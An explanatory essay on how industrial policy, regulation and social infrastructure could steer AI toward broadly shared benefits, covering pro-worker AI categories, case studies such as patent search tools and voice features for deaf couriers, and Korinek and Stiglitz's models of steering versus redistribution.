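# Industrial policy, regulation and social infrastructure as tools for steering AI toward broadly shared benefits

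## What steering a technology means

Steering a technology means deliberately changing which uses or versions of it people develop. It is different from changing how fast the technology develops or deciding who receives the proceeds. Governments have tried to steer the development of cars, computer chips, solar panels and electric power. Economists, unions and policy institutes now propose ways to steer artificial intelligence (AI), in the hope that more people will share in its benefits.

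As of December 2026, a few private companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest AI models. Their agents, programs that work through long assignments with little supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. These companies' commercial plans therefore determine much of what AI does first and for whom. Public policy is one of several influences on those plans.

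### Pace, direction and distribution

For a hospital about to buy AI for its imaging department, pace is how soon good software becomes available. A government can quicken the pace by spending more on AI research of every kind, or by approving medical software sooner.

The direction of a technology means which products developers build with it. One company might write a system that reads a scan and issues the report without a radiologist. Another might write a system that guides a nurse in a rural clinic through an ultrasound examination that the clinic could not offer before. Both are medical AI and could reach the market in the same year at the same price, but they would have different effects on health service jobs and patient care. A government steers the technology when its grants, purchases or rules favour one kind of product over the other.

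Distribution is who ends up with the gains. Suppose the system that works without a radiologist saves the hospital two million dollars a year. The vendor may take it in licence fees, the owners may keep it as profit, patients may get lower bills, or the remaining staff may get a raise. The state can then tax any of these groups and spend the revenue on others. Redistribution is only this last step, moving income or wealth after someone has earned it.

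A government can change the pace of AI development, the mix of projects or the distribution of income, and leave the other two roughly alone. Doubling every AI research grant, for example, speeds up development without changing the mix of projects. In practice the three interact, because the choice of which software to build determines much of the distribution of income before taxes. Software that cheaply does a radiologist's main task will lower the radiologist's pay, while software that lets a nurse perform a new examination may raise the nurse's.

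Public debate tends to confuse the pace of a technology with its direction. In *Direction, Distribution and Diversity! Pluralising Progress in Innovation, Sustainability and Development*, the science policy scholar Andy Stirling (2009) complained that politicians speak of "the way forward" without saying which way, and treat people who object to a particular direction as opponents of technology in general. Part of the reason may be that pace is easier to talk about. Future Agricultures' *Direction, Distribution, Diversity*, a short note on the same ideas, lists pace among the attributes that can be described as more or less. Direction can't be described that way, so a call for "more AI" leaves open which kind a hospital gets, such as an automatic reader or a guide for nurses. Stirling also thought that the usual distributional measures come too late, because they soften the unfairness of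 a path that powerful interests have already taken and do little to open paths that would help the poor.

### Jobs, tasks and wages

Economists who study these choices usually describe a job as a bundle of tasks. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a research digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of a shirt company that must decide whether to use people, machines, software or robots for each task, from design and knitting to processing, accounting and sales. A hospital nurse's tasks include giving medicines, writing notes, calming relatives and noticing when a patient is getting worse. Software that writes the notes takes over one of these tasks without eliminating the job.

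Automation means using machines or software for tasks that people did before. New tasks are work for people that did not exist until a technology made it possible or necessary. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, give the example of data science, which American statistical agencies did not recognise as an occupation until 2018. By 2024 it employed 246,000 people at median earnings of $113,000. They also cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. They define "pro-worker AI" as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by extending what workers can do. They distinguish five categories of technological change, and only the creation of new tasks meets this definition without reservation.

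The balance between automation and new tasks affects the labour share, the part of national income, or of a firm's value added, that goes to workers. A clinic that adds ten million dollars of value in a year and pays six million in wages and benefits has a labour share of 60 percent. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) showed in a formal model that new tasks always raise the labour share, while automation displaces workers and pushes it down. They applied the model to American industries and attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

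Labour's share of the American economy has been falling for decades. The official series, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), divides what businesses outside farming pay for labour by the value of their output. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charted a fall in that ratio from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. GDN Online reported a further drop to 52.9 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Acemoglu and colleagues measure labour's share of national income instead and find a smaller fall, from 58 to 52 percent between 1981 and 2016, though within manufacturing the share fell from 74 to 46 percent.

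Technology is only one possible cause of the fall in workers' share of income. GDN Online's report also named weaker unions and globalisation. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who thinks AI is a poor explanation for the record low because the recent productivity gains mostly predate it. The interpretation of the figures is also disputed. *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that taxes on production and imports grew by 87 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 percent, so some of the income that did not reach workers went to the government rather than shareholders. That is a fair correction, but workers' share is still smaller.

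More automation does not always reduce labour's share of income. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the American labour share rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century, through waves of mechanisation. They also note that in 2020 labour received 60.5 percent of gross domestic product in Northern America and 43.4 percent in Northern Africa, which is much less automated. They attribute most of these historical differences to new tasks.

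Whether workers who produce more will earn more depends on which kind of productivity rises. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the output one additional worker would add, and this is the figure an employer cares about when hiring.

Suppose a hospital laboratory receives 1,200 blood samples a day. Ten technicians analyse 100 each by hand, and the other 200 samples go to an outside laboratory. Average productivity is 100 samples per technician, and an eleventh technician would add another 100. The hospital then installs an analyser that processes all 1,200 samples with two technicians tending it, which raises average productivity to 600. A third technician would add nothing, because no samples are left to analyse, so the hospital has no reason to raise pay to attract one. If the hospital had instead bought equipment that let technicians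 run a valuable new test, each extra technician would have added something.

In *Rebalancing AI* (December 2023), Acemoglu and Johnson use this distinction to argue against the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity reliably raises wages. They accept that automation can create jobs when it cuts costs enough to increase demand elsewhere, as when mass production of cars created work in oil, steel and chemicals. They object to "so-so automation", such as self-checkout, which replaces cashiers but makes groceries hardly any cheaper because customers do the scanning. Wages also depend on minimum-wage laws, collective bargaining and custom, not just marginal productivity.

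### Four kinds of policy

Industrial policy is government action meant to shift what an economy produces or invents toward chosen activities. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) treat a choice of the form "We promote X but not Y" as its defining feature, although governments usually leave the second half unstated. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they add that the policy's purpose must be to change the structure of the economy. The goal may be growth, exports, cleaner energy or good jobs, and the means include subsidies, import protection, cheap land, tailored training and regular meetings between officials and firms. Support typically comes with conditions, such as hiring a set number of people.

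This selectiveness separates industrial policy from general support, which economists call horizontal. A science agency that funds the best proposals in any field gives general support, while a programme that pays only for AI that extends what nurses can do is industrial policy. The distinction is less clear when money must be spent in a particular place. Juhász and colleagues give the example of a government with an infrastructure budget. If it builds a port, the port must go near the copper mine or near the steelworks, so the government favours one industry whether or not it means to.

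Industrial policy and steering overlap, but industrial policy such as a subsidy that brings a chip factory to one region may have no effect on what people use the chips for. Critics of industrial policy object that officials do not know enough to choose well and that companies will lobby for the money. Juhász and colleagues accept that governments will back some failures and think the real test is whether a government can stop paying for them.

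Regulation consists of binding rules on what firms may make, sell or do. It can change a technology's direction with little public spending. For example, a rule that a doctor must sign every scan report would make it hard to sell systems that work without a radiologist. Technology-forcing regulation sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet, to make firms invent something that can.

Productivity policy helps firms and public bodies adopt better methods and tools through advice, training and adoption grants. It promotes tools that already exist, whereas industrial policy tries to change what firms produce or invent. If a hospital has bought good software that its staff barely use, a grant to train them is productivity policy. Such help mainly affects how quickly a technology spreads, though developers may also build more of the kinds of tools that many customers have learned to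 use.

Social infrastructure is the shared institutions that let people take part in economic change and benefit from it: schools, health and care services, libraries, internet access and income security. Physical infrastructure is roads, ports, power lines and cables. In a rural clinic, the fibre line is physical infrastructure, while the nurse's training and the patients' entitlement to care are social infrastructure. Internet access belongs to both, because the cable is of little use to a household that cannot afford the service. Income security, such as unemployment insurance, is also a form of redistribution.

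### From the 1966 commission to the proposals of 2026

People have wanted to direct technology, and not merely cushion its effects, for at least sixty years. In August 1964, amid fears that automation would cause lasting unemployment, President Lyndon Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, made up of employers, union leaders and academics. Congress asked it, among other things, to find ways of "channeling new technologies into promising directions". Unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent by the time the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist's blog post *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), blamed the earlier unemployment on weak demand, which had not kept up with a growing workforce and rising output per hour, and concluded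 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in an introduction outside the official text that nobody should think of slowing technology down, and that the task was "to direct technology to the fulfillment of important human purposes".

Most of the commission's recommendations concerned distribution and adjustment, including a minimum family income, public jobs for people who could find no other work, and fourteen years of free schooling. A few concerned the direction of technology. The commission wanted federal agencies to buy by performance instead of product specification, to leave suppliers room to invent, and it wanted public housing to serve as a first market for new building methods. Its members disagreed over who should choose the direction. Philip Sporn, of the American Electric Power Company, called a permanent body to study national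 goals "the denial of the essence of a free society", while five others, including the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, wanted democratic economic planning. Thomas Watson Jr. dissociated himself from every recommendation that involved computers because his company, IBM, made and sold them.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson applied the idea of steering technology to AI in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). Their article of the same year listed five steps, including equal tax treatment of labour and software and public money for AI that complements workers. With David Autor, they expanded the list to nine policy directions in February 2026. Korinek and Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) argues that steering is most valuable where safety nets work badly, and that redistribution should take over once labour has lost enough of its value. OpenAI published proposals in April,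 and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* collects ideas for governments that have no plan for large-scale job loss. In July, Windfall Trust and Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with other groups, gathered 46 people from AI laboratories, unions, civil society and international bodies in Washington. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the ideas with more support for the United States were taxes on AI wealth, wider collective bargaining, public services that do not depend on having a job, better unemployment insurance and more training. These mostly affect who gains and how workers adjust. The list for the rest of the world came closer to steering. It included open models trained on local data, worker protections in public purchasing, and a say for workers in how firms develop AI.

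These proposals use several kinds of policy tools. Governments can fund research and provide public compute (computing capacity open to researchers, small firms or public bodies). They can buy products, or promise to buy ones that do not yet exist. They can regulate AI, enforce competition law, and decide who owns the data and expertise that models learn from. Taxes on wages, machines and AI use change the cost of replacing a worker, while labour protections and bargaining give workers some control over how employers introduce AI. Advice and adoption grants spread tools that already work. Schools, care, connectivity and income security affect who can use those tools and who can cope with losing a job. The public can also own part of the AI companies, directly or through a public wealth fund that pays its returns to citizens or into the public budget. With voting rights, it might influence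 what the companies build as well as share in their profits.

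## Which kinds of AI would benefit most people

A government that wants to steer AI has to choose a target. The three that come up most often are AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, AI that solves public problems such as ill health, and general-purpose AI that everyone can afford. These targets overlap, but a tool that meets one can fall short on another.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues count AI as pro-worker only if it raises the value of expertise by extending what workers can do. They base this definition on the argument that expertise earns high pay when a valuable activity requires it and few people have it. In the United States, air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both jobs prevent collisions, but almost anyone can learn the guard's job in three days, while a controller needs years of classes and thousands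 of hours of apprenticeship. A technology can therefore lower someone's pay by making their skill either unnecessary or common.

Their five categories of technology differ in what they do to that expertise. Most of the examples come from electrical work.

| Category | What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers faster at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
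| Capital-augmenting | Makes existing machines better or cheaper | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Moves tasks from workers to machines | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do tasks that once needed other people's expertise | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
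| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic cabling | Up | Up | Yes |

A faster tool does not guarantee higher pay, because prices may fall. Suppose an electrician wires four offices a day at $100 each and earns $400. An electric wire stripper lets her wire five. If every electrician buys one and competition cuts the price to $75, she earns $375 for wiring more offices. If the price falls only to $90, she earns $450. Her customers pay less per office in both cases.

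Automation is harder on workers because it also devalues what they know. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but resisted AI, which threatened the craft that studios pay them for. Expertise-levelling tools, which let less-trained workers do more expert work, have mixed effects. Measuring blood oxygen used to require one worker to draw blood, a second to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With a pulse oximeter, a clip that reads blood oxygen through the skin, a medical technician can do the whole job. This is good for the technician but less good for the others, unless they move on to harder cases.

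Acemoglu and colleagues call technologies that create new tasks unambiguously pro-worker, because no workers already do those tasks and could be undercut. But they note that the more than 1.5 million jobs Amazon created between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, needed little expertise and paid poorly. They also note that much of the new work in America after 1980 was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, so it seldom helped the factory and office workers without degrees whose tasks machines had taken over.

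### Mechanics, patent examiners and couriers

Three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics illustrate the categories. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained person what to do next. Mechanics' pay falls even if robots never master the manual work, because airlines no longer need to pay for training. The Assistant studies trained mechanics' photographs and diagnostic data, recommends tests and completes the paperwork. It creates new work by helping mechanics tackle rare faults, but it also has a levelling effect, because junior mechanics can do what only veterans could do before. Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues call only this tool unequivocally pro-worker, because spaceflight has almost no technicians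 to undercut.

That reason holds only until the first spacecraft technicians have jobs. After that, a better version of Liftoff that trains their rivals faster is a levelling tool, though the software has hardly changed. Acemoglu and colleagues foresee this but are not very concerned, since few people enjoy competition. They also see some benefits in the Automator, since pilots and crews would spend less time on the ground and people in worse-paid jobs could become mechanics. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect. Many more Americans drove taxis and hired cars in 2018 than in 2000, while the drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average.

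Real tools are harder to classify. In 2021 the US Patent and Trademark Office gave its examiners an AI search feature called More Like This. Examiners have to find out whether an invention is new, and keyword searches could return thousands of documents to sift through. With the new feature, the examiner selects one document from an earlier search and the software lists similar patents (USPTO 2021). Before the release, a small group of examiners tried a test version on about 700 applications alongside their normal searches. By June 2024 almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one AI search feature.

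Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the feature pro-worker, on the condition that examiners use the saved time for deeper comparisons. If examiners only finish sooner, the feature saves labour without making their expertise more valuable. The patent office's incentives favour speed. *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, draws on focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, who said they put the number of applications ahead of the quality of the review. The patent office allots hours to each application (an examiner might get 16.6 for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communications) and sets output goals to match. GAO did not measure the effect of the AI tools, but examiners can hardly use saved hours for deeper work if the office shortens the allowance. Whether the feature is pro-worker therefore depends on how much time the office allots,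 which the software's developers do not control.

The best evidence on results comes from food delivery in China. Couriers often have to phone customers to get through a locked gate, which is difficult for deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers. In mid-2022 one of the two main platforms added a feature that lets these couriers choose or type a message, which software speaks to the customer by phone in a natural voice. *Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) compared the change in these couriers' performance with the change among non-disabled couriers over the same period. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally.

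Deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers earned about 10 percent less an hour than other couriers and received over 30 percent more bad ratings, which carry fines, before an AI tool was introduced. The tool closed about two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings, three-quarters of the gap in speed at the customer's end, and a third of the hourly pay gap. Couriers with profound hearing loss gained most. Mitchell Hoffman gave these figures in a recorded Hoover Institution interview, *AI For Hearing-Impaired Workers* (2026). They may change, because the June 2026 working paper by Chen and colleagues was temporarily unavailable pending an update.

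Acemoglu and colleagues count the voice tool as pro-worker because it makes the couriers' other skills more useful. By the categories in their own table, though, it combines automation, because software makes the phone call, with levelling, because a group of workers can now complete a task that other couriers already did. It created no new occupation. The outcome was good because the software took over something these couriers could not do, so it devalued none of their skills. The tool also made money for the platform, and the rival platform soon copied it, which weakens the claim that markets undersupply pro-worker AI, at least where many workers need it. Hoffman thought government might need to do little in this case, though companies may not find it worthwhile to build tools for rarer disabilities.

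### Two objections to the definition

Economist Joshua Gans wrote in his newsletter that the definition contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more workers a capability makes that capability less scarce and may lower its price. Mass education did the same to literacy, ending the advantage of the few who could read and write. By the logic of the five categories, universal schooling has mixed effects on workers, yet people don't generally call schools bad for workers. Gans regards his own job as a teacher as expertise-levelling.

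Part of this objection can be answered, because the price of a skill depends on demand as well as supply. Hundreds of thousands of Americans have become data scientists and the job still pays well, because demand for their work grew too. New tasks raise demand, so workers' capabilities and the value of those capabilities can rise together. Acemoglu and colleagues also write that technologies outside their definition are not necessarily undesirable, and concede in a note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" do not always mean the same thing. They could rate schooling as "ambiguous" for the wages of people who are already educated and still support it. They even recommend a kind of levelling, in which looser licensing rules would let nurse practitioners with better tools do some of the work of doctors.

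Their answer means that a programme funding only unambiguously pro-worker tools would have passed over the pulse oximeter. If officials also fund ambiguous tools, they need another test to choose among them, such as the effect on low-paid workers' earnings, because the definition does not supply one.

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* makes a different objection. The think tank argues that living standards rise largely because people do old tasks with less labour, and that the five categories would have favoured a better hand tool for planting seeds over the tractor. ITIF classes the tractor as labour-augmenting, though it fits the automation category at least as well, since it took over work that people had done by hand. The tractor fails the pro-worker test in either category.

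Acemoglu and colleagues call automation neither immoral nor intrinsically undesirable, but they want policy to encourage a neglected kind of technology, which they define only by its effect on workers' expertise. That definition leaves out benefits to consumers, such as the cheaper food that tractors made possible, which policymakers still have to weigh against farmhands' losses. It also leaves out the benefit of ending unpleasant work. ITIF points to low job satisfaction among hand packers, cashiers and laborers, who might prefer a machine to do the job if they could find a better one. It cites official figures showing that about 66 percent of American workers who lost a job they had held for at least three years had found another. The other third had not, though some of them may have retired.

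### AI for public problems

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, classifies AI by the problem it solves. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *The direction of AI innovation in the UK*, contrast three attitudes. "Accelerationism" aims to make AI better, cheaper and more widespread. "Safety-ism" aims to avoid clearly defined risks. "Directionism", their own position, uses grants, public purchasing and access to public infrastructure to reward products that serve a government's stated goals. One British goal was to halve the gap in healthy life expectancy between regions of England. Officials would have to narrow this goal, for example to childhood health and then to the food around children, until it was specific enough for firms to build products for. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, later widened directionism to include competition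 policy and public stakes in AI. Their version also includes pro-worker AI.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan assembled a database of 3,256 British firms to find out what they were building. They started from a directory kept by the national research funder, added 63 firms it had missed, and used a language model with web search to collect and summarise information about each one. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to assess whether each firm's product addressed a narrow problem and whether it served a single sector. Software that detects damp in homes would count as highly specific, unlike software that improves "business processes" for anyone. Only 15 percent of the firms offered a specific solution in a specific sector.

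The database counts the firms in each sector by business function, such as marketing or research. It gives no single share for health, education or climate, because a firm can appear under several sectors. In the function with the most firms, 1,021 were active in health, 359 in education and 126 in renewable energy and climate. Most of the health firms sell general products to hospitals and other customers. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan sorted 200 specialised health products. Of these, 24 percent were for diagnosis, 16 percent for drug discovery and 12 percent for prevention, and none linked schools, employers and local services to improve a community's health. Of 211 transport firms, 32 worked on autonomous vehicles and only two on journeys that combine several kinds of transport.

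These figures are rough. Researchers checked the summaries for only 50 firms, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan call the findings "indicative and experimental". Firms that use AI without advertising it are missing. Each firm counts once, so a start-up with three employees weighs as much as Google Health. Most importantly, the 15 percent figure is based on how specific products are, which is a poor guide to their social worth. A program that picks the best moment to offer a gambler another bet would count as specific, while a general transcription tool that frees nurses from typing would not. IPPR's press release, *First-of-its-kind analysis of more than 3,000 UK AI firms* (2025), blurred this difference by stating that only 15 percent of firms work on "specific societal problems". The full study is more careful and acknowledges that general improvements can add up. Factories, for example, gained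 little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, and much more once they had rearranged their buildings around them.

A government that directs AI at a public problem has to decide which goals come first, because the same technology can serve one goal and work against another. Driverless cars, for example, could widen access to transport for people in the countryside who cannot drive, but they could also increase emissions by leading people to travel further and live further out. Taxi drivers could lose their jobs too, because solving a public problem does not in itself protect employment.

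### Wide access to general-purpose AI

A government could avoid these choices by trying to give everyone access to capable general-purpose AI and letting people find their own uses for it. One argument for this is that general models have often beaten specialised ones, so a grant for a specialised tool may be wasted if a general model soon outperforms it. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan describe how the financial data company Bloomberg trained a model on its own financial records, but GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, beat it on most tasks.

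Access does not guarantee that people can use AI where they need it. The Chinese couriers benefited because a platform built the voice feature into its delivery app, and Yanyou Chen pointed out in the Hoover Institution interview that employers in other trades may lack the means to develop such tools. Britain's competition regulator has also warned that concentration among the makers of general models could raise prices and distort choice. At its extreme, wide access would mean a tool that lets anyone do anything without training. Acemoglu and colleagues grant that such a tool would have many virtues, but labour would lose its scarcity value.

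A cheap AI doctor brings the three targets into conflict. Suppose a company can build one of three products with the same model:

- An app diagnoses patients at home for $2 a consultation. It does best on wide access, and it may also serve a public goal if it reaches regions with few doctors. For doctors it is automation.
- A tool helps nurse practitioners treat cases that doctors used to handle, at $40 a visit. Nurses gain and doctors face new competition, so the pro-worker verdict is ambiguous. Patients pay more than for the app but have someone to examine them.
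- A system helps specialists perform a treatment that was previously impossible, at $20,000 a patient. It creates new expert work and is the most clearly pro-worker of the three, yet it may reach very few people.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that US public health insurance could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. So they support the nurse's tool, even though their definition ranks the specialist's system above it. IPPR would instead ask about prevention, because a quarter of the British health products in its database already concern diagnosis and few concern prevention.

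### Telling the categories apart in advance

Officials who award grants have to judge a tool before anyone has used it much, and two existing products show how difficult that is. A start-up developed Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It prompts workers through their tasks, shows them how to remove a grease stain, and uses a camera to check the result. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two products use much the same technology, but regard only Companion as potentially pro-worker, because its makers intend to support workers' autonomy. They admit they cannot predict whether employers will end up using Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

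A tool can also change category as it improves. An assistant from the electrical company Schneider Electric drafts maintenance reports, and engineers who use it reportedly finish them in half the time. The engineers correct its recommendations, so it counts as collaboration. If the drafts become good enough that nobody needs to correct them, the same product automates the report. This matters more for AI than for cable strippers because developers keep improving the underlying models.

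Gans concludes that economists should ask what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, before they promote particular technologies. Some features of a tool are still clear at the outset: whether the user is a patient or a nurse, who makes the final decision, and whether the tool could undercut an existing occupation. A funder could require that a diagnostic tool be designed for nurses and leave the final decision to them, but could not know whether hospitals would then hire more nurses or pay them better.

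## Why markets may choose the wrong direction, and when to redistribute instead

A government that pays for the nurse's diagnostic tool instead of the home app overrides a choice that developers, hospitals and patients would otherwise make. The economic case for doing so rests on four premises: companies choose technologies for profit and ignore how the gains will be distributed; some of these choices also make the economy as a whole poorer; compensating the losers through taxes and transfers is expensive or politically infeasible; and officials can tell which direction would be better. Someone who accepts the other premises but thinks redistribution costs little can still prefer to let markets choose and then share the proceeds. Those who doubt that officials know enough have little reason to steer, however badly markets choose.

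The least controversial part of the argument is that sales are a poor guide to social value. Daron Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) compares antibiotics with dietary supplements. Billions of people have taken both, but most people would agree that antibiotics have done more good.

### An example with three technologies

Suppose a country uses technology A, which yields a total income of 100. Workers get 60 and company owners get 40. Technology B would yield 110, with 55 for each group. Without intervention, companies will switch to B because their owners gain 15, even though workers lose 5.

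The government could allow the switch and compensate the workers. Some of the money is lost, because collecting taxes costs money and people work less, invest less or hide income to avoid paying. If half is lost, taking 12 from owners gives workers 6. Workers then have 61 and owners 43, so both are better off than under A. Compensation fails only if more than two-thirds of the money is lost.

Technology C is less productive than B. It yields 102, with 51 for each group, so compared with A, workers lose 9 and owners gain 11. Compensation now works only if at least 9 of every 11 units transferred reach the workers, so no more than 2/11, or about 18 percent, can be lost along the way. If half were lost, owners would have to give up 18 to deliver 9, leaving them with 33, less than the 40 they get under A.

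| Technology | Total | Workers | Owners | Loss in transit at which compensation stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 100 | 60 | 40 | |
| B | 110 | 55 | 55 | 67 percent |
| C | 102 | 51 | 51 | 18 percent |

The case for steering is therefore strongest against technologies that shift a lot of income and add little output. Self-checkout, Acemoglu and Johnson's example of "so-so automation", resembles C. A technology that makes the country much richer resembles B, and blocking it would give up income that even an inefficient tax system could redistribute.

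### Korinek and Stiglitz's model

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz built a general model of this trade-off. People in the model own different amounts of capital and different kinds of labour, which firms combine to produce output. The variable A describes the technology and might represent the share of tasks that machines do. An imaginary planner chooses A to maximise the population's welfare, and may give some people's welfare more weight than others'.

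If the planner can redistribute money at no cost, she chooses the technology that maximises output, then redistributes until an extra dollar would do the same good whoever received it. Competitive firms choose the same technology because they also maximise output, so the planner needs to change only who gets the proceeds.

Without transfers, everyone lives on what their own labour and capital earn, and the planner can help poor people only by choosing technologies that raise their earnings. Korinek and Stiglitz show that she stops turning the dial where

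Σᵢ θᵢ uᵢ′(cᵢ) (F_ℓA · ℓᵢ) = 0

Here θᵢ is the weight on person i's welfare, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is how much an extra dollar benefits that person, which is more if they consume little. The term in brackets is the change in person i's earnings when the dial turns slightly. It combines F_ℓA, the change in pay for each kind of labour and capital, with ℓᵢ, the amount of each that the person owns. The planner adds up everyone's gains and losses, weighted by θᵢ and uᵢ′(cᵢ), and stops turning the dial when the sum reaches zero.

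A tax or subsidy on the technology can lead firms to the same point. Its rate is

τ = −F_ℓA · Cov(uᵢ′(cᵢ), ℓᵢ)

with the value of an extra dollar scaled to average one across the population. The covariance is positive when the people who supply a kind of labour tend to be those who need money most. A technology that raises the pay of that labour then has a negative tax, which is a subsidy. Suppose the next step of automation would raise owners' income by $3 and cut workers' by $1. Firms would take it, because output rises by $2. A planner who counts a worker's dollar as worth three of an owner's is exactly indifferent, so she sets a tax of $2 on the step and firms stop there.

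Real governments have transfers, but lossy ones. In a 2025 version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz kept the formulas above and added a condition for this case:

F_A = Σᵢ mᵢ (F_ℓA · ℓᵢ)

F_A is the extra output from raising A slightly, and mᵢ is the share of the last dollar of tax on person i that is lost. If nothing is lost, the right-hand side is zero and the planner maximises output, as before. If taxing the winners wastes a lot, she stops short of maximum output.

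Limiting automation can raise workers' earnings with a surprisingly small loss of output. In one application of the model, the policy choice is the share of tasks that machines do. With equal amounts of capital and labour, output peaks when machines do half the tasks, and workers earn half of it. By the model's formula, holding automation at 40 percent reduces output by only 2 percent and raises workers' total earnings by almost 18 percent, because they now receive 60 percent of a slightly smaller total. Output is nearly flat around its peak but falls faster further away, so holding automation at 20 percent reduces it by more than 17 percent. The calculation keeps the amount of capital fixed, whereas real owners might invest less or move their money abroad.

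In the model, better machines can also raise wages more than tools that make workers more productive. Take an economy where labour and capital each earn 50 and firms cannot easily replace one with the other (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Doubling the productivity of either machines or workers raises output to 133. But wages rise to 89 if machines become more productive, because there are then too few people to work with the extra machine capacity, and fall to 44 if workers do, because there is then more labour than the machines can use.

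The ranking reverses when firms can easily replace workers with machines. Korinek and Stiglitz think the evidence makes it more plausible that replacement is difficult, but that evidence comes from older machines. A better scanner makes a radiologist more valuable, whereas software that reads scans competes with her, and improving it lowers her wage. So the result supports spending on equipment that needs a person, but gives little support for spending on AI that does the person's task.

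Korinek and Stiglitz's 2020 draft also covers effects on consumers. If people buy little more of a product when its price falls, making it more efficiently reduces demand for the workers who produce it. But progress that lowers the price of goods poorer people buy raises their real income even if their pay stays the same. A planner following this model would therefore count cheaper food as a benefit.

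### How costly redistribution is

Replacing the income people get from jobs is expensive. Korinek's *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* cites a calculation that paying every American adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion, well over half the federal budget at the time. That figure overstates the cost of compensation, because most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing. In the example above, workers needed only 5 to be as well off as before.

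Compensating only the people who lose out is cheaper, but the government has to identify them. Suppose a translator and a bookkeeper each earn $50,000. The translator's pay has halved because of AI, while the bookkeeper has always earned that much. An income tax treats them alike. In theory, a government that could tax every good and every kind of labour and capital at a separate rate might do best not to steer technology, even without payments tailored to each person. But no real tax code sets separate rates for translators and bookkeepers.

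Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, make the most detailed case for redistribution. They divide workers into three groups. The first, such as routine coders and customer service staff, do tasks that AI can take over. The second, such as machine learning engineers, help to build AI and are also useful elsewhere. The third, such as doctors, teachers and managers, neither do such tasks nor build AI, but benefit from using it. As AI improves, wages fall for the first group, grow faster than the economy for the second, and grow in line with the economy for the third. Total output rises, so a tax on the second group can pay for compensation that leaves every group better off.

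The tax rate depends on the aim. If the aim is to keep the coders' consumption at its old level, the rate first rises as their wages fall, then declines because a smaller share of the engineers' growing income is enough. If the aim is for everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. If one company controls AI, it charges more, which slows both adoption and job losses. Its profits are at first too small to fund the compensation, so the government has to tax the engineers as well, but later the profits alone are enough.

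Jackson and Kanik's results depend on the assumption that everyone works the same amount whatever the tax, so no money is lost in redistribution. In the example, the choice between technologies A and C depends on that loss. Their model shows that the money to redistribute exists, but it may not be enough if some is lost along the way.

In an earlier paper, Korinek and Stiglitz thought that, under plausible conditions, taxes that do little damage to the economy could compensate the losers even if machines came to dominate human labour. Their later argument for steering relies more on politics. Their 2022 slides start from the premise either that incentives or politics make large-scale redistribution impossible, or that paid work has value in itself. Stiglitz has since warned that AI will worsen political as well as economic inequality, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz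 says not only can AI take your job*. If so, the people who would pay the taxes would also have more power to refuse them.

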